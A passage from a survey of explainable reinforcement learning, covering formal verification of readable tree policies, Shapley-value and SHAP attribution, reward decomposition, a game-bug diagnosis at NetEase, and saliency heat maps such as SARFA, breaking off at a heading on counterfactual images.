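Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every state in a region, including states that no test run has visited. A basic query checks whether any state in a given region leads the policy to choose one of a given set of actions. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a lander's policy would ever push the craft towards the ground when it is below a certain height. If the solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical conditions, returns "satisfiable", such a state exists and the craft may crash. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there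 is no such state.

A person could answer this query for a small tree by listing the comparisons on the path to each leaf that ends in the dangerous action. If one of those comparisons requires a height above the limit, a craft below the limit can't reach that leaf. If this holds for every such leaf, the tree never chooses the dangerous action below the limit. A network has no such list of cases to check. Kohler and colleagues cite a result that the computation needed to verify a network can grow exponentially with the number of its parameters, and their own tests on small networks fit that pattern.

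Checking whether an agent will succeed requires a model of how the environment responds, not just a query about a single action. Bastani and colleagues had such a model for a simplified version of Pong, with one paddle and a ball that bounces off the other three sides. To prove that the paddle never misses, they used the solver to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The same result applies again after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length.

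The tree had 31 nodes and, like the network it copied, had played perfectly. But the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. This is the best demonstration of the case for readable policies, because they found a fault that the score did not reveal, repaired it without retraining, and proved that the repair worked.

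The network from which the tree was distilled did not fail on that counterexample, so distillation may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network has other counterexamples.

Their other results are more limited. For cart-pole, they used the solver to prove that a tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. They also wanted to prove that a tree brings the pole to rest, but neither their tree nor the network did so, although both had perfect scores. To get a tree that did, they had to distil a controller designed for stability instead. They had no model of the environment for the full game of Pong, so they could only measure how far the inputs can shift from a given state before the tree changes its action.

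That measurement took under three seconds per state. A verification tool for networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out on the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues point out that the two tools are very different pieces of software, so the times don't show how much of the gap comes from the policies. This doesn't affect the Pong repair.

Verma and colleagues proved that their racing program changes the acceleration command by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings. They also proved upper and lower limits on the commands, but concede that these are of little use here because the simulator enforces much tighter limits. A proof is only as useful as the property it checks, and Kohler and colleagues call designing queries that cover all risks an open problem.

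Even a short policy needs this work. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined equations for two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The equations earned about the same average reward as deep networks. But from some starting points, the system they controlled misbehaved for a very long time, and sometimes forever in a repeating cycle. Cyranka and colleagues confirmed these cases with computer-assisted proofs, and found significantly more of them for the equations than for the networks. Changing the simulator's time step or its method of calculation could also expose such behaviour, which matters when moving a controller from a simulation to a real machine.

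These results count against the idea that simplicity alone makes a policy safer, so the case for readable policies has to include verification. They are not evidence against readable policies that someone has verified.

### Regions, logical rules and safety restrictions in 2026

Three papers from 2026 take different approaches to policies that are too complicated for one small tree. Deproost and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each region its own linear formula. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest, which makes the regions a Voronoi partition. The algorithm starts with one region and fits a formula to the network's recorded decisions. Among the states far from the centre, it then finds those where the formula's action has the lowest expected reward, according to the network's Q-values, and places new centres among them.

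In one run on the continuous version of Mountain Car, three regions were enough. The region around the bottom of the valley has the formula

$$\text{force} = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

For a stationary car at position −0.5, this gives a force of −0.64, which pushes the car left. The linear policy that Kohler and colleagues print pushes right from the same position. Both strategies make sense, since the car needs a run-up and can start on either side. The reader can find out which strategy each policy uses with one calculation.

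With the paper's main settings, the method needed about six regions for Mountain Car, 56 for the lander and 117 for a two-legged walker, where it also lost a good deal of reward. Placing the centres at random took 152 regions for the lander and 364 for the walker, so the Q-values help to keep the policy small. One weakness is that the selection rule picks states where the expected reward is low, whereas VIPER's weights measure how much a mistake could reduce the reward. A state in which every action leads to a crash would therefore rank high for a new region, although no formula could improve the outcome. Another weakness, which Deproost and colleagues acknowledge, is that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight, even though the formulas are easy to read.

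*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) produces rules that are closer to ordinary language. It uses inductive logic programming to search for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples. Each example consists of the facts that were true in a state, the action the agent took, and the actions it did not take. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, one rule is that the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

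People had to design the facts in these rules, such as "a requested shelf is to the north", before the search could begin. The rules are also only a surrogate for the network that controls the robots, so they lack the main advantage of a readable policy. The approximation is loose. Veronese and colleagues measure an activation rate, the share of an agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same state. In the warehouse it rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Even that figure may overstate the fit, because the measure doesn't penalise recommending several actions at once. A rule that recommended moving forward in every state would score 100% for that action. The rules for picking up or putting down a shelf fitted much better than those for moving, so a user could trust them more.

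Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network in control and make only its safety restrictions readable. They start from a shield, a component that works out how likely each action is to lead to an accident and blocks those above a set limit. A shield is usually an enormous table, which is nearly as hard to understand as the network. Rieder and colleagues explain it in three stages, and illustrate them with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7:

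- The first tree sorts states by risk. The obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, so this state is critical: some actions are safe and others aren't.
- A second tree covers only the critical states. The distance is below 5 metres, so the car may only brake.
- If the user asks why it can't keep its speed, a third tree shows what would follow. The car would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

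For a three-lane motorway with variable speeds, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, while a single tree had 555 nodes. In the staged version, the first tree had 57 nodes and trees of the second kind averaged about 45. The first tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does.

This is a sensible compromise for a task where a network drives well and the main concern is accidents. The user learns why an action is forbidden, but not why the network chose one allowed action over another. The method also needs a model of the environment with a finite list of states. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their trees help users.

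### What the case depends on

The argument for a readable policy holds only if the policy's inputs mean something to the reader, there are not too many of them, and the policy is short enough to read.

Of these conditions, having few inputs may be the hardest to meet. Kohler and colleagues used the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for how easily a person could work out that action. They tested which properties of a task predict this time for good small policies, and the number of inputs mattered far more than any other. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and a simulated running robot task, which has 17. None of their policies, including small networks, solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

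A tree can be too large to read even when its inputs are few and clear. For the running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes. Its action in any one state is easy to trace, and a solver may still be able to check it, but the whole tree is too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER in general, since its trees can grow too deep for people to work through the decisions themselves. One remedy is to let each branch test a combination of inputs, such as whether the height plus twice the speed exceeds a limit. The tree then needs fewer branches, but each one is harder to understand. User studies are needed to find out whether people understand such trees, because node counts don't measure this.

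### Getting readable inputs from images

An agent that sees only a screen doesn't meet the first condition, and the usual solution is object detection. A detector lists the type and position of each object in a frame, and comparing successive frames gives the objects' speeds. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree used inputs like these, namely the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the paddle. A tree can then test whether the ball is above the paddle.

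The detector is usually a neural network, so part of the system remains unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* lists several detectors that other researchers have used for games. A detector may miss an object, report one that isn't there or misjudge a position, and the policy then acts on that mistake. Because a tree relies on thresholds, even a small error can change what it does. If the paddle moves up whenever the ball is more than two pixels above it, an error of three pixels can reverse the decision.

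*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes equations that use detected objects to play *Adventure Island 3*, where the detector's precision was about 85% and the policy scored 3,250 points. On *Adventure Island 2*, which looks similar but not identical, the same detector's precision fell to about 52% and the policy's score to 1,950. Detection errors can't explain the whole drop, because the game itself had also changed. The score of the teacher network used to train the equations fell much further, from 3,000 points to at most 150.

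Detection errors also limit what verification can establish. The proof for simplified Pong shows that the paddle never misses if the tree receives the ball's true position and speed. If a detector estimated those numbers from camera images, its errors could make the paddle miss even though the tree and the proof were still correct. Anyone who uses a readable policy with images therefore has to test the detector separately, on the kind of images the agent will encounter in use.

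## The case for numerical attribution: scoring each input

For some tasks, no short, readable policy performs as well as a deep network. An engineer can keep the network and compute how much each input contributed to its decisions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) take this approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* because the reinforcement learning systems that could do the most good depend on powerful models such as deep networks, and simpler replacements can often represent less. Scoring the inputs does not change the trained network's behaviour, so its performance stays the same.

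Like decision trees, scores need named inputs, such as sensor readings, and work best when the reader knows the machine. Hickling and colleagues point out that an operator watching an AI run a production line knows far more about the system than a member of the public riding in a self-driving car. They also suggest explaining the recorded data after an accident, to find the fault, prevent a repeat or settle an insurance claim. An investigator can spend hours on one decision, so even slow methods are practical.

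### Sharing the credit between two queues

Most of these scores derive from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For an agent, the players are the *n* inputs, and *v*(*C*) is the network's output when only the inputs in the set *C* are known. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

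where *F* is the set of all inputs. The bracket is the change in the output when input *i* becomes known after those in *C*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes, over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose a traffic-light agent measures two queues, N on the north-south road and E on the east-west road. Its probability of giving north-south a green light is 0.50 with neither queue known, 0.80 with only N known, 0.40 with only E known, and 0.90 with both. Two inputs can become known in two orders:

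| Order | Change from N | Change from E |
|---|---|---|
| N first, then E | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| E first, then N | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | **+0.40** | **0** |

The scores add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and 0.50. N scores 0.40 and E scores zero, because E lowers the probability of green when it is added first and raises it by the same amount when it is added after N, so the two effects cancel. An operator who read the zero as "this sensor is not needed" would be wrong, because if the sensor for E failed while N was still working, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

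A sensor that the network ignores would also score zero, so the score can't distinguish it from a sensor whose effects cancel. Averaging the size of the scores over many decisions doesn't help if the effects cancel within each decision. The engineer has to look at the four probabilities, which is easy for two inputs but impractical for 20.

The method's appeal is its mathematical guarantee. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies these conditions: the scores add up to the total change, two players with identical effects get the same score, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and a player's score in a combination of games is the same combination of its scores in the separate games. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members in which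 two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each scores one third. The conditions ensure that credit is divided consistently, but a single number per input may not be enough to understand the decision.

### Why exact scores are out of reach

With two inputs, there are four sets of known inputs to evaluate. Each further input doubles the number, so *n* inputs require 2ⁿ evaluations. The lander's eight inputs need 256, and the racing car's 29 sensors would need more than 536 million for a single decision. Each evaluation is an average over many possible states, because a network can't run with inputs missing. Practical methods therefore approximate the scores.

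LIME avoids the sum. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how LIME creates many variants of one situation by replacing the values of some inputs and keeping the rest. It runs the network on each variant and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original and penalizing complicated formulas. The formula's coefficients are the scores. LIME's inventors chose the weights by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that the resulting scores may not add up to the network's output. An input's score can also fall when the network comes to rely on it more.

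Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP to repair this. Their KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but drops the penalty and gives a variant with *k* of its *M* inputs known the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With these weights, the regression gives Shapley values. For the lander, a variant with one known input gets a weight of 0.125 and a variant with four gets 0.00625, so the first counts 20 times as much. In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the variants. It works with any model, but it is slower than methods that use the model's structure, as *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) notes.

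For a linear formula whose inputs vary independently, the SHAP score of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value. In their docking trees, Gjærum and colleagues instead used the coefficient times the value itself. If a ship always approaches at about the same speed, speed can get a large score from the docking formula at every step but a SHAP score near zero, because it is always close to its average.

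DeepSHAP works backwards through a neural network, computing scores for its small components and combining them layer by layer. This is fast, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network as roughly linear. TreeSHAP computes scores for decision trees, whose branching structure makes the calculation manageable.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly, so it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Integrated gradients instead moves the inputs in small steps from a baseline to their actual values, averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the input's total change. For example, a lander's throttle might equal its falling speed, up to a maximum of 1. At a falling speed of 2, a slight change in speed wouldn't affect the throttle, so the gradient is zero. From a baseline speed of 0, the gradient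 is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average of 0.5 times the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which accounts for the whole throttle. The score depends on the baseline, and would be 0 if the baseline speed were 1.

These methods compute the explanation for each decision from scratch. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network to predict the Shapley values for any state, so that each explanation takes one quick calculation. They tested this method, FastSVERL, on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In their largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training converged after about as many updates as in versions with 24 and 30 inputs. This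 shows that the method runs at that scale, but its accuracy there is unknown because nobody can compute the exact values for a game that large. Users must also trust the second network's explanations, even though they can't interpret that network either.

### What counts as an absent input

All of these scores depend on what the method substitutes for an unknown input. In the falling lander example, changing the baseline changed the answer, and the choice of baseline matters even more when inputs vary together.

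In an example by Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car passes two road signs. The first has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. Suppose the car obeys the arrow and ignores the distance. Numerical attribution would score how much the arrow and the distance each contributed to the car's right turn at the first sign.

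One option is to draw the unknown value independently of the known ones. With only "10 miles" known, the arrow is equally likely to point either way, so the probability of turning right stays at 0.50. The arrow then scores 0.50 and the distance scores 0, which matches how the car works. But the calculation uses the car's response to a left arrow with 10 miles, a sign that doesn't exist on its route. A network's response to an impossible state may be meaningless, because the network wasn't trained on such states.

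The other option is to average only over states that fit the known values. The sign with "10 miles" always points right, so the distance is enough to predict the turn. The arrow and the distance now score 0.25 each, although the car never uses the distance.

Beechey and colleagues mostly use the second option. They argue that real networks use every input to some degree, so guaranteeing a zero score for unused inputs matters little, whereas impossible states make the scores uninterpretable. Other researchers prefer the first option because of that guarantee. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the network's calculation uses has good reason to choose the first option, while the second suits someone who wants to know which readings carry the information behind a decision. Users often can't choose, because the popular SHAP software offered only approximations that treat the inputs as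 independent, as Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023.

### A robot arm with connected inputs

When a network controls a physical machine, one of its inputs may affect another. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) studies a network that moves a lever with a robot arm. Its eight inputs are three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Moving a joint changes both its angle and the gripper's distances from the lever.

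Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, which ignores causal links between inputs, with causal SHAP, which requires someone to specify those links. When causal SHAP sets a joint angle to a known value, it also lets the inputs that depend on that angle change, and includes those indirect effects in the angle's score. They ran the trained network on the real arm for 15 episodes and applied both methods to three moments: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it.

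KernelSHAP and causal SHAP gave noticeably different explanations of the same decisions. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP to the joint angles. In the pulling example, KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the network's four outputs. Remman and colleagues find the causal version more sensible because three of the outputs move the joints, and it is hard to control a joint without knowing its position.

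In the grasping example, however, causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the lowest score overall, while KernelSHAP gave it the highest. Remman and colleagues call the low score curious, because the lever's position ought to matter to a robot about to grasp it. They think the method probably moved some of the lever's credit to the inputs that affect it. The software also required them to state that the joints affect the gripper's opening, which isn't necessarily true.

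The study shows that scores depend on assumptions about the machine, but it again tests those assumptions mainly against human intuition. Causal SHAP is worth the effort when engineers know the machine's causal structure well and want to credit the original cause. Remman and colleagues consider such explanations most useful to developers and data analysts, and expect other users to need them in a different form.

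### Explaining the action, the forecast or the result

A classifier has one output to explain, while an agent has its action, its forecast of future reward and the reward it then earns. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that an input can have a different score for each of these. Most earlier studies, including those of the docking ship, the car's speed control and the road junction, applied SHAP to the action, and a few applied it to the forecast. According to Beechey and colleagues, none explained how the inputs contribute to the agent's performance.

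To measure each input's contribution to the expected return, the method hides some inputs from the agent in one state only. In that state, the agent takes each action with the average probability that its policy gives that action across states that match the remaining inputs. In every other state, the agent sees all the inputs and acts as usual. Shapley values then divide the resulting change in expected return among the inputs.

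Beechey and colleagues later applied all three versions to the two road signs. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. The table shows the scores when unknown values must fit the known ones. The arrow and the distance get the same score in each case.

| What the scores explain | First sign (right, 10 miles) | Second sign (left, 2 miles) |
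|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 each | +0.25 each |
| Return obtained | 0 | +2.5 each |
| Predicted return | −0.25 each | +0.25 each |

At the first sign, the information determined the turn, so both inputs get credit for the action. But the other turn leads to the destination by an equally long route, so the information did not affect the return. The forecast scores are negative because the first sign shows that the car is still far away. Without any information, the predicted return would be the average of 8 and 9, and knowing the sign lowers it by 0.5. At the second sign, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Without the sign, the car would guess and get an average return of 4 instead of 9, and the two inputs share the difference.

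Scoring inputs by their effect on the agent's predicted return can be especially misleading. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero from every position. Every square then scores zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block. If the squares are scored by their effect on the return obtained, the opponent's two marks score highest, as a player would expect.

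An input can also harm performance. In a taxi simulation, the passenger's destination gets a negative score before the taxi picks up the passenger. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting tends to drive to the destination too early.

Someone investigating a strange action should score each input by its effect on that action, while someone deciding which sensors most need a backup should score inputs by their effect on the return. Using the return takes the most work of the three, since it requires running or modelling the altered policy in the environment. A published chart of SHAP scores is hard to use unless its caption identifies the quantity being explained.

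### Splitting the reward instead of the inputs

Shapley values explain why an output differs from its average, but users often want to know why the agent chose one action over another. Reward decomposition answers that by giving each type of reward *c* its own Q-value, as in the lander example. These parts add up to the Q-value that the agent uses to choose:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a car's reward has one part for progress and one for safety. Braking has a Q-value of 2 for progress and 9 for safety, for a total of 11. Accelerating has 6 for progress and 3 for safety, for a total of 9. Braking scores 2 points higher because it gains 6 in safety and gives up only 4 in progress. The totals alone would show a narrow preference but not the large trade-off behind it.

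*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) introduced this list of differences as an explanation. For rewards with many parts, it adds a shorter version that gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If firing an engine gains 8 points for speed, 5 for distance and 1 for angle but loses 6 for fuel, the speed gain alone outweighs the fuel loss, so the user sees only speed and fuel.

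*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game with a "gopher" reward and a "ground" reward. Moving left has a Q-value of 0.882 for the gopher reward and 0.683 for the ground reward, while moving left and firing has 0.486 and 0.730. Moving left is better by 0.396 on the gopher reward and worse by 0.047 on the ground reward, so the preference for moving left comes from the gopher reward.

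The parts are only trustworthy if the agent learns them in the right way, because every forecast depends on what the agent does later. An older method learns each part as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold and treasure, where an agent directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while walking into the wall seemed to leave the agent free to collect the gold as well, because each part of the forecast was based on a different plan. Their own method learns every part as if the agent will go on to choose the action with the highest total. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world, where they could compute the correct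 values, their trained network's errors fell almost to zero.

Applying the method to the lander shows why the agent fires its main engine. Close to the pad, the agent's choices should depend mainly on landing safely and not crashing. Instead, its preference for firing the engine came almost entirely from the step-by-step rewards for slowing down and approaching the pad, and other decisions followed the same pattern. The agent landed safely, so neither its score nor a list of important inputs would have revealed this. This matters to an engineer because an agent that pursues the step-by-step rewards may behave badly wherever earning those rewards doesn't lead to a safe landing.

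Decomposition can also expose errors in the forecasts. In another version of the lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive Q-values for types of reward that can only be negative, and traced them to the software that adjusts the network's weights. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for a simple strategy game with six types of reward. The agent seemed never to attack its allies unless it had no other option, but it forecast large penalties for harming them when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these forecasts while still trying random actions, so they included the harm that such actions would do.

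Reward decomposition has an advantage over SHAP and LIME, which approximate the network from outside, because its parts add up to the numbers that the agent compares when choosing an action. This holds only if the designers split the reward before training. An engineer could train separate forecasts for an existing network, but these would predict the consequences of its actions without being the numbers it used to choose them. The reward must also divide into parts that mean something to the user, which it can't if a game's only reward is 1 point for winning.

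More recent work also divides the forecast by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) estimates when the agent expects each reward, which a division by type doesn't show. *TalkToAgent* (2025) divides the forecast both ways and also gives DeepSHAP scores for the inputs. It saves engineers some work by using a language model to rewrite the reward function to return each part separately, but they should still check that the parts add up to the original reward.

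### Tracing a game character's mistake

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the games company NetEase report one of the few cases in which scores helped to repair a system in commercial use. Their method, TabularSHAP, records the states an agent meets and the actions it takes, trains a large collection of decision trees to predict those actions, and applies TreeSHAP to the trees. The scores therefore describe a surrogate and not the network itself, but the method is fast and needs no access to the network's internals. It also did well in several of its developers' own fidelity tests.

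NetEase used numerical attribution for computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players use a special skill immediately after a basic attack. The agent made two basic attacks before using the skill, and the engineers wanted to know why.

They first looked at the scores over many fights. The inputs that counted most towards using the skill included whether it was available, the fighter's position in a sequence of moves, and whether the opponent was on the ground. These seemed reasonable, so they turned to one recorded fight in which the agent attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used the skill at step 12. They had expected it to use the skill at step 11, so they computed the scores for that action at that step. The input that counted most against it was availability, which had a value of 0.

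The skill should have been available, but the engineers found a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the game did not register that the fighter was still on the ground, so it marked the skill as unavailable. After the engineers fixed the bug, the agents learned the expert sequence.

This case suits the method unusually well because the crucial input had a name, and the engineers reading the scores knew what its value should have been and had time to study a recording. The scores identified the input, and people then worked out why it was wrong. An engineer who suspected the availability signal could have found the same 0 by printing the state at step 11, so the scores mainly saved the team from checking many other inputs first. Xiong and colleagues say that finding such faults by trial and error usually takes many slow rounds of retraining, but they don't report how long this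 search took or compare it with another method.

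## The case for visual explanation: heat maps and recorded behaviour

An agent that plays from the screen receives only pixels, not named inputs like the one that led the NetEase engineers to their bug. A viewer can't interpret the score for a single pixel, but if software overlays all the scores on the screen, the viewer can quickly see that they cluster around a ghost. Nobody has to build an object detector first, because the viewer already recognises the ghost.

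A heat map can also reveal that an agent relies on something nobody thought to name. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame to encode the move a strong player would make, and trained agents to copy that player. They trained other agents on frames with random hint pixels. Both groups played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Heat maps showed that the first group was responding to the hint pixels. An engineer listing the objects in Breakout beforehand would have included the ball, the paddle and the bricks, but not the hint pixels.

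The maps also helped diagnose an agent that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents didn't mark the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Three ways to make a heat map

The most direct way is to change part of the image and see whether the network's output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small circle around one point, run the network again and compare the results. The saliency of the point (*i*, *j*) is

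$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where *I* is the sequence of frames so far, *I*′ is the same sequence with the newest frame blurred around that point, and π*ᵤ* is the network's list of raw scores for the actions. If blurring the ball changes three scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes nothing, the saliency there is 0. They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

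They chose blurring because a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to. Other methods, such as RISE, cover the image with many random masks. RISE is one of the four methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021). Saulières also describes work by Iyer and colleagues, who find whole objects by template matching and compute a saliency for each one.

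Gradient methods are faster because they need only one pass backwards through the network. The simplest version colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. Greydanus and colleagues found such maps hard to read, and suggest that the gradient often points towards changes that no real screen would show. Grad-CAM avoids single pixels. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes

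$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where *Aᵏ* is the *k*-th feature map and α*ₖ* is the average gradient of the chosen action's output with respect to that map. The result is bright where patterns that favour the action appear. It works on a trained network without any changes, but the picture is coarse. The last convolutional layer of a standard Atari DQN has feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so the whole screen gets only 49 values.

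Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, they receive 4, 2 and 0. The total stays the same in every layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value.

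Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) changed this rule in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. In most of the convolutional layers, their version assigns the whole amount to the largest contributor (6, 0 and 0 in the example). On one Ms. Pac-Man screen, the proportional rule highlighted nearly every object, while the new rule highlighted only the area around the player. The network and the screen were the same, but a viewer would conclude from the first map that the agent was watching the ghosts and might conclude from the second that it wasn't. A heat map therefore needs a caption that names the method, and separate tests are needed to find out whether any of these maps is faithful.

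### SARFA: which parts mattered for this action

The blurring formula adds up the changes for all actions, so it also marks objects that have little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to fix this. Its main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's queen and rook. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so older methods mark it as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing one of the black pawns makes a different bishop move better, so some methods mark that pawn too.

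SARFA removes or blurs one feature at a time, which changes the state from *s* to *s*′, and then makes two measurements. The first is how much the chosen action *â* loses its lead over the others. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero.

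The second measurement is how little the change disturbs the other actions. SARFA computes a softmax over those actions alone, before and after the change, and measures the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}$$

*K* is 1 if the other actions keep their shares relative to each other, and approaches 0 as the disturbance grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two measurements, which is low whenever either of them is low:

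$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 4 and two alternatives have 2 and −3. The table shows what happens when different pieces leave the board.

| Role of the removed piece | Q-values afterwards | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | Δ*p* | *K* | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps all three moves equally | 1, −1, −6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supports only the chosen move | 2, 2, −3 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 | **0.55** |
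| Holds back the third move | 4, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The first piece would rank highest by the fall in the Q-value, the measure Iyer and colleagues used, and the third would rank highest by Δ*p* alone. Only the combined measure identifies the piece that supports the move.

But the correction for other actions is weaker than it looks. If the third move had started with a Q-value of 2 instead of −3, *K* would be 0.75 and the piece holding that move back would score 0.45, not far below the supporting piece's 0.62. The saliency also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward would leave the agent's best move the same but change the softmax and therefore the map.

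Puri and colleagues name three more limits of SARFA. It only removes features, so it can't measure the importance of an absence, such as an empty file that lets a rook through. It may create states that the game doesn't allow, such as Pong without a paddle. It also treats each feature separately. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and both would score zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them. Shapley values solve the last problem by removing features in combination, but they require much more computation.

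### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map can only mark what is in the image. If a delivery robot slows down because a child has just run behind a parked van, the map can mark the van but not the child. It also can't mark anything else the agent remembers but can no longer see.

Memory makes one of the best-known heat maps hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. While the agent was lining up the shot, the heat maps showed it responding to little besides its own paddle, not even to the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable.

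That may be right, but the method allows another explanation. It blurs only the newest frame, and this agent's network carries information over from earlier ones. If the network had already encoded the ball's path, blurring the ball for one frame would have little effect. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the network's stored values by 1%. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledge that the agent may be sensitive to any change at that moment.

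The Pong map also illustrates that a bright spot shows which part of the screen matters to the agent, but not why. A map that highlights a ghost could come from an agent that is avoiding the ghost, chasing it, or using it as a landmark.

### Counterfactual images

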